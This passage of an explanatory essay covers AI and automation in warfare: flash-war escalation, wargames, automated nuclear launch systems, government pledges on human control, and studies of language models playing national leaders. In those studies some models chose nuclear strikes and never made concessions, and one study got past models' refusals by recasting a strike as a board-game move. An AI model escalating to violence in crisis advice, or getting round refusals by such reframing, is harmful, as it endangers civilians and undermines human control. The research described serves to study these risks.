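Similar mistakes have continued in the Iran war of 2026. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, amid Iranian drone and missile threats, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed* (2026). The pilot ejected. The US military blamed "incorrect targeting". Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, contrasts that phrase with the military's reluctance to speak of friendly fire. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that war. The F-16 investigation is still under way. Since the shot came from another fighter,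 which normally fires only when its crew decides to, the incident looks more like a hasty identification than an automatic launch.

### How a flash war could start

In all these cases only one side fired by mistake. Some researchers fear a flash war, in which automated forces react to one another before people can step in. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares this danger to stock market flash crashes, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, makes a similar argument.

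Escalation might begin with a patrol drone that strays over a border or misclassifies a ship's turn as an attack. Or one side might send a drone close to the other's forces to see how they react. An automated system on the other side fires. The first side's systems detect the shot and fire back, which triggers more fire. By the time anybody in either capital understands what is happening, people may have died, and leaders then have to decide whether to retaliate for losses that nobody intended.

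Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a country takes a step it didn't intend, for example because a machine malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it has crossed a line the other side considers serious. An automated exchange could involve both, with an accidental first shot and deliberately chosen settings that turn out to be more provocative than anyone expected. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the need to fight at machine speed and automation bias both make unintended escalation more likely.

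Checking the sensors would also help less than it did in the nuclear false alarms. In June 1980, officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. In a flash war, only the first alarm is false. After that, both sides' sensors detect real attacks, so an officer who checks them will become more confident that firing is right.

Whether such an exchange grows or dies out depends on how many replies each attack provokes. Let *R* be the average number of automatic replies to one attack, where each reply is itself an attack on the other side. If *R* is below 1, then

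average number of attacks, including the first = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

If *R* is 0.5, one mistaken shot leads to an average of two attacks, including the first. If *R* is 0.9, it leads to an average of ten. If every attack provokes two replies and each round takes ten seconds, there will have been 15 attacks after 30 seconds and 127 after a minute. A person who needs 30 seconds to notice and stop the exchange would be much too late to prevent a serious clash, but could still keep it from growing far larger.

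*R* depends mostly on what the weapons are allowed to shoot at. A ship's gun that hits only incoming missiles gives the other side very little to respond to, so its *R* is close to zero. A system that also attacks the ship or launcher that fired the missile could push *R* above one. The case for automation is strongest for weapons like the ship's gun, which are also the least likely to start a flash war as long as they hit the right targets.

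### A wargame with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation, explored these questions with a wargame and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players took the parts of China, the United States and American allies in a future crisis in East Asia, with many AI and autonomous systems on both sides. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines. A later article by Fukuda recounts the moves:

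| Who moved | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system | Little, because the carrier was not very modern |
| United States and Japan | Held exercises near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences fully automatic | China watched |
| China | Blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, on its AI's instructions | The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed |
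| China | Used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | An unmanned cargo ship sank |
| United States and Japan | Sent forces to hunt the submarines | China shot down unmanned aircraft |
| United States and Japan | Sank a Chinese submarine with a crew | The first people died |
| China | Fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets | The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory |

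The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Speed matters less in Fukuda's account. The Americans did not understand a blockade that an AI had planned, and the Chinese players may have thought that sinking unmanned craft carried little risk because nobody would die. The blockade and submarine campaign would presumably have taken days or weeks, much longer than a flash war would. The fully automatic missile defences provoked no reply.

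The game is better evidence that automation can cause misunderstandings than that machines can fight a war in seconds. RAND called its study exploratory, and different players might have made other choices. It is still worrying that players sometimes chose to show resolve by giving their machines more freedom. A real government might also reduce human control on purpose, to make its threats more believable.

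According to Fukuda, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, because mistakes then happen faster and kill people. In the war game, the United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and put machines in the line of fire, while China mostly did the reverse. But this left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves, which helps to explain why a country might choose the more dangerous arrangement.

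### Is a war like a flash crash?

Nobody has observed a flash war. The argument relies heavily on the comparison with markets, especially the crash of May 2010, and in some ways a war would be worse. An exchange can pause all trading and cancel bad trades afterwards, but nobody has the power to pause two armies or undo a missile strike. One side can pause its own weapons, though it may suffer if the other side keeps firing.

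But military forces have to cross physical distances, which slows them down. A trading program can send an order to an exchange in a fraction of a second, while a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to reach a target 100 kilometres away. A cruise missile flying just under the speed of sound needs about 17 minutes to travel 300 kilometres. At those distances, even if both sides' computers react instantly, people have time between rounds of attacks to notice what is happening and perhaps stop the next round. When opposing ships and drones are close together, people may have only seconds.

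Military forces also run out of weapons sooner than trading programs run out of orders. Knight Capital's router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, while a large American destroyer has fewer than a hundred missile launch cells. In the example where attacks double every ten seconds, a local force could use up its ammunition within a minute or two. People might then have a chance to intervene, although sinking a few ships could already have started a war.

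Stopping is also more likely to limit the damage with weapons than with trading programs. When trading programs withdrew from the market in 2010, prices fell further, whereas a weapon that stops firing when the situation is uncertain usually makes an exchange of fire smaller. Stopping is a risk for the weapon's owner, but that risk may be acceptable on a routine patrol.

Governments can also decide not to treat an incident as the start of a war. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew after an emergency landing. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone down into the Black Sea. Neither incident led to fighting, but people on both sides had time to choose their response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare as one danger among several, and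 argues that AI's overall effect on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after an attack. A country confident that it could retaliate has less reason to hurry after a skirmish between drones.

Cyber and electronic warfare fit the comparison with markets better. Programs can attack and reply at the speed of a network, and distance offers little protection. Fukuda thinks that defenders there will inevitably leave people out of the loop, and that the results could lead to serious escalation. (Language models have chosen nuclear escalation in some simulated crises, but they were advising on strategy or playing leaders, which is a different danger from automated forces reacting within seconds.)

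Governments can reduce the danger at sea and in the air by keeping forces apart. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports on another wargame, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The game was set during a crisis in the South China Sea involving large numbers of American and Chinese drones and unmanned vessels. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who organised it, noted that existing rules for avoiding collisions either don't mention unmanned craft or require things they cannot provide, such as a lookout on duty. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own craft even if China refused to. Shugart thinks they would give up little by doing so, because they would probably program their craft to behave that way anyway.

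## Should a nuclear launch ever be automated?

If a machine could launch nuclear missiles by itself, leaders might never get the chance to choose against war, as they still could after a clash between drones. No government has said it has given a machine this power. The Soviet Union came closest with its Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", and a few American strategists want their country to build something like it.

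### What Perimeter checks

Soviet engineers built Perimeter so that the country could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Somebody turned the system on.
2. Sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. If they found such signs, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
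4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter kept a human in the loop, since the missiles would not launch until that official acted. But he would have been underground with no superior to ask, and outsiders don't know how free he would have been to refuse. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

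Requiring several conditions at once makes a mistake less likely, as long as the conditions don't fail together. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false sign of an explosion and a 1 in 100 chance that the link to the leaders breaks. If the two faults are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But an accident at a weapons depot might shake the ground and cut the cables. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about eleven times as high.

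### The case for a dead hand

An attacker might hope to win a nuclear war by killing the other side's leaders before they can order a reply. The usual argument for a dead hand, which would launch the reply automatically, is that killing the leaders would then gain the attacker nothing.

A dead hand could also reduce the pressure to launch on warning. Leaders who know that their country can retaliate even if they are killed can wait to see whether anything explodes. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that the system existed to avoid a tragic mistake. A leader with an ambiguous radar warning could switch it on and wait. None of the well-known false alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no bomb went off.

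The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. A secret system can't deter an enemy, but it can calm the leaders who know about it. The secrecy therefore fits Yarynich's account fairly well, but it doesn't show whether Soviet leaders would have waited.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own dead hand. They worried that faster and stealthier missiles would leave the president too little time to respond, and suggested a system that used AI to carry out responses chosen in advance. To solve that problem, the system would presumably have to act while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. It would then lose Perimeter's best feature, its reliance on detecting actual explosions, and depend instead on warning sensors, which have been wrong several times.

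The United States also has less need for such a system. Its missile submarines would probably survive an attack, and people can order retaliation if the president is dead. As Schwartz and Horowitz note, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in various circumstances. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. These arrangements carry risks too, since an officer could act without good reason, but they also allow someone who has doubts to hold back.

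### Making a threat believable

A country could also use an automated launch system to get its way in a dispute. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite a devastating reply. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make such threats more credible. The irrationality of launching wouldn't stop a computer unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account. A leader who hands it the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

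The other side doesn't have to think a launch is likely. In a simple model, it backs down if

chance of a launch × loss from a launch > value of what it would give up

If a government thinks a nuclear strike would be 50 times as bad as abandoning an ally, a launch risk above 2% is enough to make it abandon the ally. Suppose it puts the risk at 1% when a person controls the missiles and 3% when a machine does. It would then stand by the ally in the first case and abandon it in the second, even though it thinks a launch very unlikely in both.

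Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automation affects a nuclear threat in a study of more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, while others read that a computer would attack automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. When the launch was automated, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and the politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down.

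The politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, which is odd if credibility made them back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. The nine-point difference also amounts to only a handful of people in a group this size. The scenario told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove that without revealing the code. Other countries would have good reason to doubt the claim, since a convincing bluff would bring the same benefits at less risk.

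Such threats could also backfire. In a 2025 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz report that an automated threat raised public support for military spending and lowered it for nuclear disarmament, compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons.

### Mistakes, sabotage and the off switch

Programmers could make a machine do some of what officers did during past false alarms, such as comparing satellite data with radar data or checking whether an alert shows the hundreds of missiles expected in a real attack. But the programmers would have to foresee each kind of mistake. In 1995, for example, Russian radar correctly detected the Norwegian rocket, but the crew didn't have Norway's letter announcing the launch.

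Detection would be even harder in the Estonian scenario, because the system's sensors would have to recognise a NATO "intervention". A nuclear explosion is fairly easy to identify, but an intervention might begin with a few aircraft crossing a border, which could also be a navigation error.

Hackers are another danger. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a government or terrorist group might break into an automated launch system to start a war between two of its enemies, or to stop the system's owners from retaliating. If the system relied on machine learning instead of fixed rules, its owners might not understand its decisions well enough to notice the tampering.

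An off switch would help with both mistakes and sabotage, but it would weaken the threat, because opponents could hope that leaders would use it. The threat would again be only as believable as the people who make it. Without an off switch, nobody could correct an error. This trade-off is a much bigger problem for a system used to win disputes than for Perimeter, which was supposed to act only after an explosion on home soil. Schwartz and Horowitz think automated threats might work, but still advise NATO countries not to build them.

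The case for automatic retaliation is strongest for a country whose leaders and missiles are both easy to destroy. But that country would get most of the same protection from making its missiles harder to find and giving officers the authority to retaliate.

### What governments have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. The 2026 statements and one of the 2022 statements were made for review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where member states discuss every few years how well the treaty is working.

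| Date | Who | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National AI strategy for defence |
| August 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for the review conference |
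| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation at a meeting |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Report to the review conference |
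| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Report to the review conference |

None of these is a treaty with inspections or penalties. The British strategy and the two 2026 reports describe national policy, which a later government can change. The August 2022 working paper is a political commitment by three allies. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), it never mentions AI, though its wording is broad enough to cover it.

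Biden and Xi's affirmation matters because it came from two rivals, but it covers only the final decision. Neither side explained what "human control" requires. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written after a Chinese missile test in July 2026, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear whether the two countries had taken any steps in line with the statement.

Section 1638 is part of an enacted law, but the Emerging Technology Observatory gives its heading as "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally uses for opinions that have no legal force. Its text does describe it as US policy. It also says that AI should not compromise the working of the weapons or the checks that an order is genuine, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S.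 Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section.

Russia's position is less clear. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it said, they have no clear legal definition. In its 2026 report, Russia promises strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. Perimeter is hard to reconcile with that promise, since it passes on launch authority when those leaders seem to be dead. Russia could reply that the leaders approve this in advance when they switch the system on.

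China said in November 2025 that people must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must stay under human control. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control over nuclear decisions, so Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear powers that have not made such a statement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that rule out autonomous launch decisions. In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, complained that there were still no agreed definitions or sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he urged Presidents Trump and Xi to start such talks at the summit planned for that month in Washington.

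### AI before the decision

A president can make the final decision in person and still rely on what machines have reported. Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, thinks the agreement on launch decisions draws attention away from this problem. Nuclear decisions also draw on ordinary intelligence reports, surveillance and conventional forces, all of which increasingly use AI. An error in one program could pass into the next, and the people making the decision might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

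AI could, for example, make two sources of evidence look more independent than they are. In the crisis from the earlier false-alarm calculation, a satellite alarm was about as likely to be real as false. If a separate radar, which raises false alarms only one time in a thousand, also reports missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99.9%. But if one AI program interprets the data from both, and half the time it wrongly detects missiles in the satellite data it makes the same mistake with the radar data, the chance is only about 66%. The president's screen might show "confirmed by two sensors" in both cases.

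The pledges differ in what they cover. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and section 1638 refers only to carrying out the president's decisions. The 2022 working paper and the 2026 US report also cover "informing" a decision, which in principle includes warning and advice. But an analyst who forwards a computer's assessment without being able to check it would still count as a human in the loop, at least on paper.

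The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse vast streams of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the remark and worries that programs could next draw up a menu of possible strikes for a president with only minutes to choose and little chance to ask what the menu left out. Kimball wants governments to keep AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems. That would prevent a program from launching anything, but it wouldn't stop a person from acting on a false report.

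*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, considers much of this fear misplaced. It argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that armies want AI for finding moving targets, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

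This argument is persuasive about handing over the launch decision, although Soviet leaders did let a machine determine who would inherit it. It is less persuasive about computers influencing that decision. A leader who would never knowingly obey a computer may still believe a computer-generated image. The same commentary reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online.

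Faster analysis might also give leaders more time to decide. If AI cut the officers' assessment of a warning from three minutes to one, the president could have up to twelve minutes instead of ten. But a military that values speed might use those two minutes to launch sooner, and the previous head of Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "accelerate decision-making". AI may also leave leaders with less time. According to AI Frontiers, it helps new hypersonic missiles steer around sensors and defences, so leaders may have less than ten minutes to decide instead of 15 to 30.

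Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, would go further and have AI advise commanders. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines a model of Chinese decision-making that predicts how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base with conventional weapons. It might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among several, and people would make the decision.

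Planners already have to guess how an enemy will react, so a better estimate would be useful, but it would be hard to check. Analysts would need the outcomes of several hundred similar crises to tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk with reasonable confidence, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. Wiener's learning machine had the same problem. A figure like 2% might also be harder to ignore than a general's judgment, because it looks much more precise.

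### Language models as crisis leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they play national leaders. In each of 150 games, one model played all eight countries in an imaginary world for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All the models showed some escalation, but GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

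The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and one reason it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues warned that the model was not typical of those companies release, though people can sometimes undo the safety training of released models.

Small changes to a model's instructions can make a large difference. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. At its normal settings, it took about six nuclear actions in ten games. When instructed to think about de-escalation before acting, it took none, and its average escalation score fell by 57%. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature, but one small model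 in one game is weak evidence for that.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

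The simulations reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower, though still extreme, level of escalation, and a rule meant to simulate accidents raised it to the maximum.

Time pressure seems to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games with no deadline, but every time in games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios might explain part of the change. Still, testing the model only without a deadline could have made it look much more cautious than it would be with one.

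The rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Under those rules, a model that never makes concessions may simply be playing well. Real leaders also have to think about their own citizens, their allies and the rest of their lives.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

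The two results are less far apart than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The average game in Payne's study included about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, then

chance of nuclear use in a game = 1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

The chance per decision would have to be about 9% to reach 95% of games. So the difference in counting explains a good part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the different models, rules and scenarios.

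Even the language the instructions are written in can change whether a model recommends a launch. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The instructions were to win and didn't mention civilians or morality. Five models launched in most runs in every language tested. But when its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. The launch rates may therefore reveal little about what the same models would advise in a real crisis.

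None of these studies compared the models with people playing the same games or answering the same questions. They also tested general-purpose models, whereas a military would probably add its own instructions, data and tools, which could make a model more or less cautious.

The simulations are more useful as a warning about relying on models for advice. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time, whereas an officer with ten minutes to decide would probably ask only once. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

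## How is human control over weapons argued for and against?

The nuclear powers' promises about human control are short and loosely worded, but governments have gone into much more detail about other weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapon systems for more than ten years, and in September 2026 they agreed that using such weapons lawfully requires human control and judgement. They still disagree about what that involves and whether a treaty should require it.

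Campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. People must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force, though the standard's exact meaning is disputed. Four separate arguments support it.

### Four arguments for a requirement

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | The laws of war oblige attackers to judge what they may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. These duties belong to people. | People must keep enough control over attacks to make those judgements. |
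| Accountability | Somebody must answer for an unlawful killing. A machine cannot, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. | People should use only weapons whose attacks they can foresee and control. |
| Moral | Only someone who understands what a death means may decide to kill. Machines lack that understanding. | A machine should not decide to kill. |
| Safety | Every complex weapon sometimes fails. A fast one can make many mistakes before anybody notices, and nobody can bring back the dead. | People must limit the weapon beforehand and be able to stop it. |

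Machines keep improving, so it matters which of these arguments would survive a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The legal argument for human control would lose part of its force if a machine could tell tanks from buses more reliably than a soldier. The laws of war give an attacker three main duties. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality means holding back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precaution means taking practical steps to check the target and spare civilians. The more reliable machine would be better at distinction, but proportionality has no agreed right answers to score it against, because nobody can measure how many civilian deaths a destroyed radar is worth. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that the law leaves this to the commander,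 by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". So a person still has to make the judgement, but the argument doesn't show when, and it might be enough to make it before launch.

More accurate weapons would lead to fewer unlawful killings, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for each one. If a weapon picks the wrong target once in ten attacks, a commander who uses it near a village is reckless. If it does so once in a million, using it is reasonable, and it would be harsh to blame the commander for the one bad attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition delivered at the Geneva talks, argues that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of the system is a key part of that control.

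The usual reply to the accountability argument is that somebody switched the weapon on. The overview *Warfare* (2026) accepts that it may make more sense to blame this person than the tool, but adds that this may seem unfair if the machine did something unpredictable. People also make many honest mistakes in war without going to prison. The US Army charged no one after a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Applying the accountability argument to accidental killings therefore means holding machines to a stricter standard than armies apply to people. The argument is stronger against a government that might use a machine's unpredictability as an excuse.

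The moral argument for human control doesn't depend on accuracy, so it would apply even to a perfect machine. But if soldiers kill the wrong person in 3 attacks out of 100 and a machine does so in 1, insisting on human decisions means 20 more innocent people die over 1,000 attacks. Their families might take little comfort in knowing that a person made the decision. It is also hard to say when a machine "decides". A commander who sends a missile to destroy a particular radar has already chosen to kill its crew, while one who sends a drone to find and kill anybody carrying a rifle has left much more of the choice to the machine.

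The safety argument for human control can hold even if machines are more accurate than people, because copies of a machine can all fail together. If 1,000 soldiers each decide once whether to fire, with a 2% chance of a mistake, they will make about 20 mistakes, and hardly ever more than 35. Suppose 1,000 copies of a machine replace them, and each errs only 1% of the time, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared software fault makes every copy fire wrongly. The average falls to about 11 mistakes, but the worst case rises to 1,000. If the chance of a shared fault were above about 1%, the machines would be worse on average too. Limiting how many copies are in use, and how far each can reach, reduces this danger, which better accuracy alone doesn't remove.

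### What control could require in practice

The Geneva talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its members set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, known as the GGE on LAWS, whose chair kept a draft that changed as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of December 2025, lists practical measures on which the group had provisionally found consensus:

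- People should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- They should be able to anticipate and control its effects.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without them, for example by learning as it goes.
- They should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

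An example makes these measures easier to judge. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Some, such as Israel's Harpy, find radars by picking up their signals. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars before an air raid. The enemy moves the radars on trucks and switches them on only briefly, so nobody can choose a particular radar to hit before launch.

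| Limit | Setting for this mission | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Signals from two known types of military radar | An attack on a civilian airport's radar |
| Area | A square 10 km on each side | Radars in places the commander has not checked |
| Duration | One hour | Changes since the check, such as refugees on a road |
| Number of attacks | Two munitions, which can attack once each | A fault that repeats itself many times |
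| Knowledge of the setting | Recent pictures and a map of hospitals and homes | A lawful target where an attack would kill many civilians |
| Deactivation | A radio command to abort, and a timer that disarms the warhead | A munition still searching after the raid is over |

A simple formula shows why area and time matter:

expected false targets = false targets per square kilometre per hour × area × hours

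Suppose the munition would wrongly accept one object as a target per 10,000 square kilometres per hour. If it searches 400 square kilometres for six hours, it will meet an average of 0.24 false targets. With the limits in the table, it will meet an average of 0.01. These limits have a military disadvantage, because a radar crew that guesses the time limit can avoid attack by leaving its radar off for an hour, although the radar can't guide missiles at the aircraft during that time.

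Deactivation is the weakest of these protections. A munition diving from 1,000 metres at 100 metres a second hits the ground in ten seconds. An operator watching through its camera might have time to notice a school bus beside the radar and abort, but not if the enemy has jammed the link. The timer ends the search on schedule but doesn't stop a wrong dive. The December draft would accept a self-destruct mechanism instead of a working link, so most of the control over such a weapon has to come before launch.

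Even then, the commander doesn't know which radar the munition will hit, or exactly when and where. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the legal and ethical difficulties to this gap in the user's knowledge. The group also wants the rules to cover weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. Otherwise an army could avoid the rules by having someone press a button whenever the machine prompts them. Human control is fairly strong in the radar mission because the commander makes real choices, but it would be weak if the area were a whole province and the time limit were a week.

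### The Red Cross proposal and the Pentagon's directive

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, would allow the radar mission but ban some others. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and on those that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not pose a serious risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also worries that police forces, criminals or terrorists might use such weapons.

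Under the ICRC's proposal, other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time a weapon finds it. A military radar is much less likely to stop being a lawful target. Many governments support a similar mix of bans and limits, which a joint paper to the CCW (2025) calls a "two-tier" approach.

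Because the ICRC's ban depends on what sets a weapon off, it permits a weapon that kills a radar's crew by attacking the radar. Anyone who fully accepts the moral argument may find this distinction hard to defend. It makes more sense on legal and safety grounds, because a machine can recognise a radar's signal far more easily than a soldier's attempt to surrender.

US policy, set out in the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgement doesn't have to mean manual control.

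| | Red Cross proposal | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Allowed, after approval by senior officials |
| Other targets | Only military objectives by nature | Any lawful target |
| Time and area | People set limits for each use | The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions |
| Defending a crewed ship against missiles | Allowed | Allowed, without the senior approval if an operator supervises |
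| Legal form | A treaty that binds its members | A policy that the US government can change |

The directive is stricter than the word "appropriate" suggests. It requires realistic testing, and the radar munition would probably need senior officials' approval before development and again before it entered service. But the deputy defence secretary can waive that approval when there is an urgent military need. The directive deals mainly with how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves a weapon, and it sets no limit on the size of the area in which a commander can use one.

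The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026).

### The case against new rules

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't feel fear or anger, or want revenge for dead friends. Because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can wait until it is sure of a target, even under fire. *Warfare* adds that machines' actions might be more transparent. It cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of US Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

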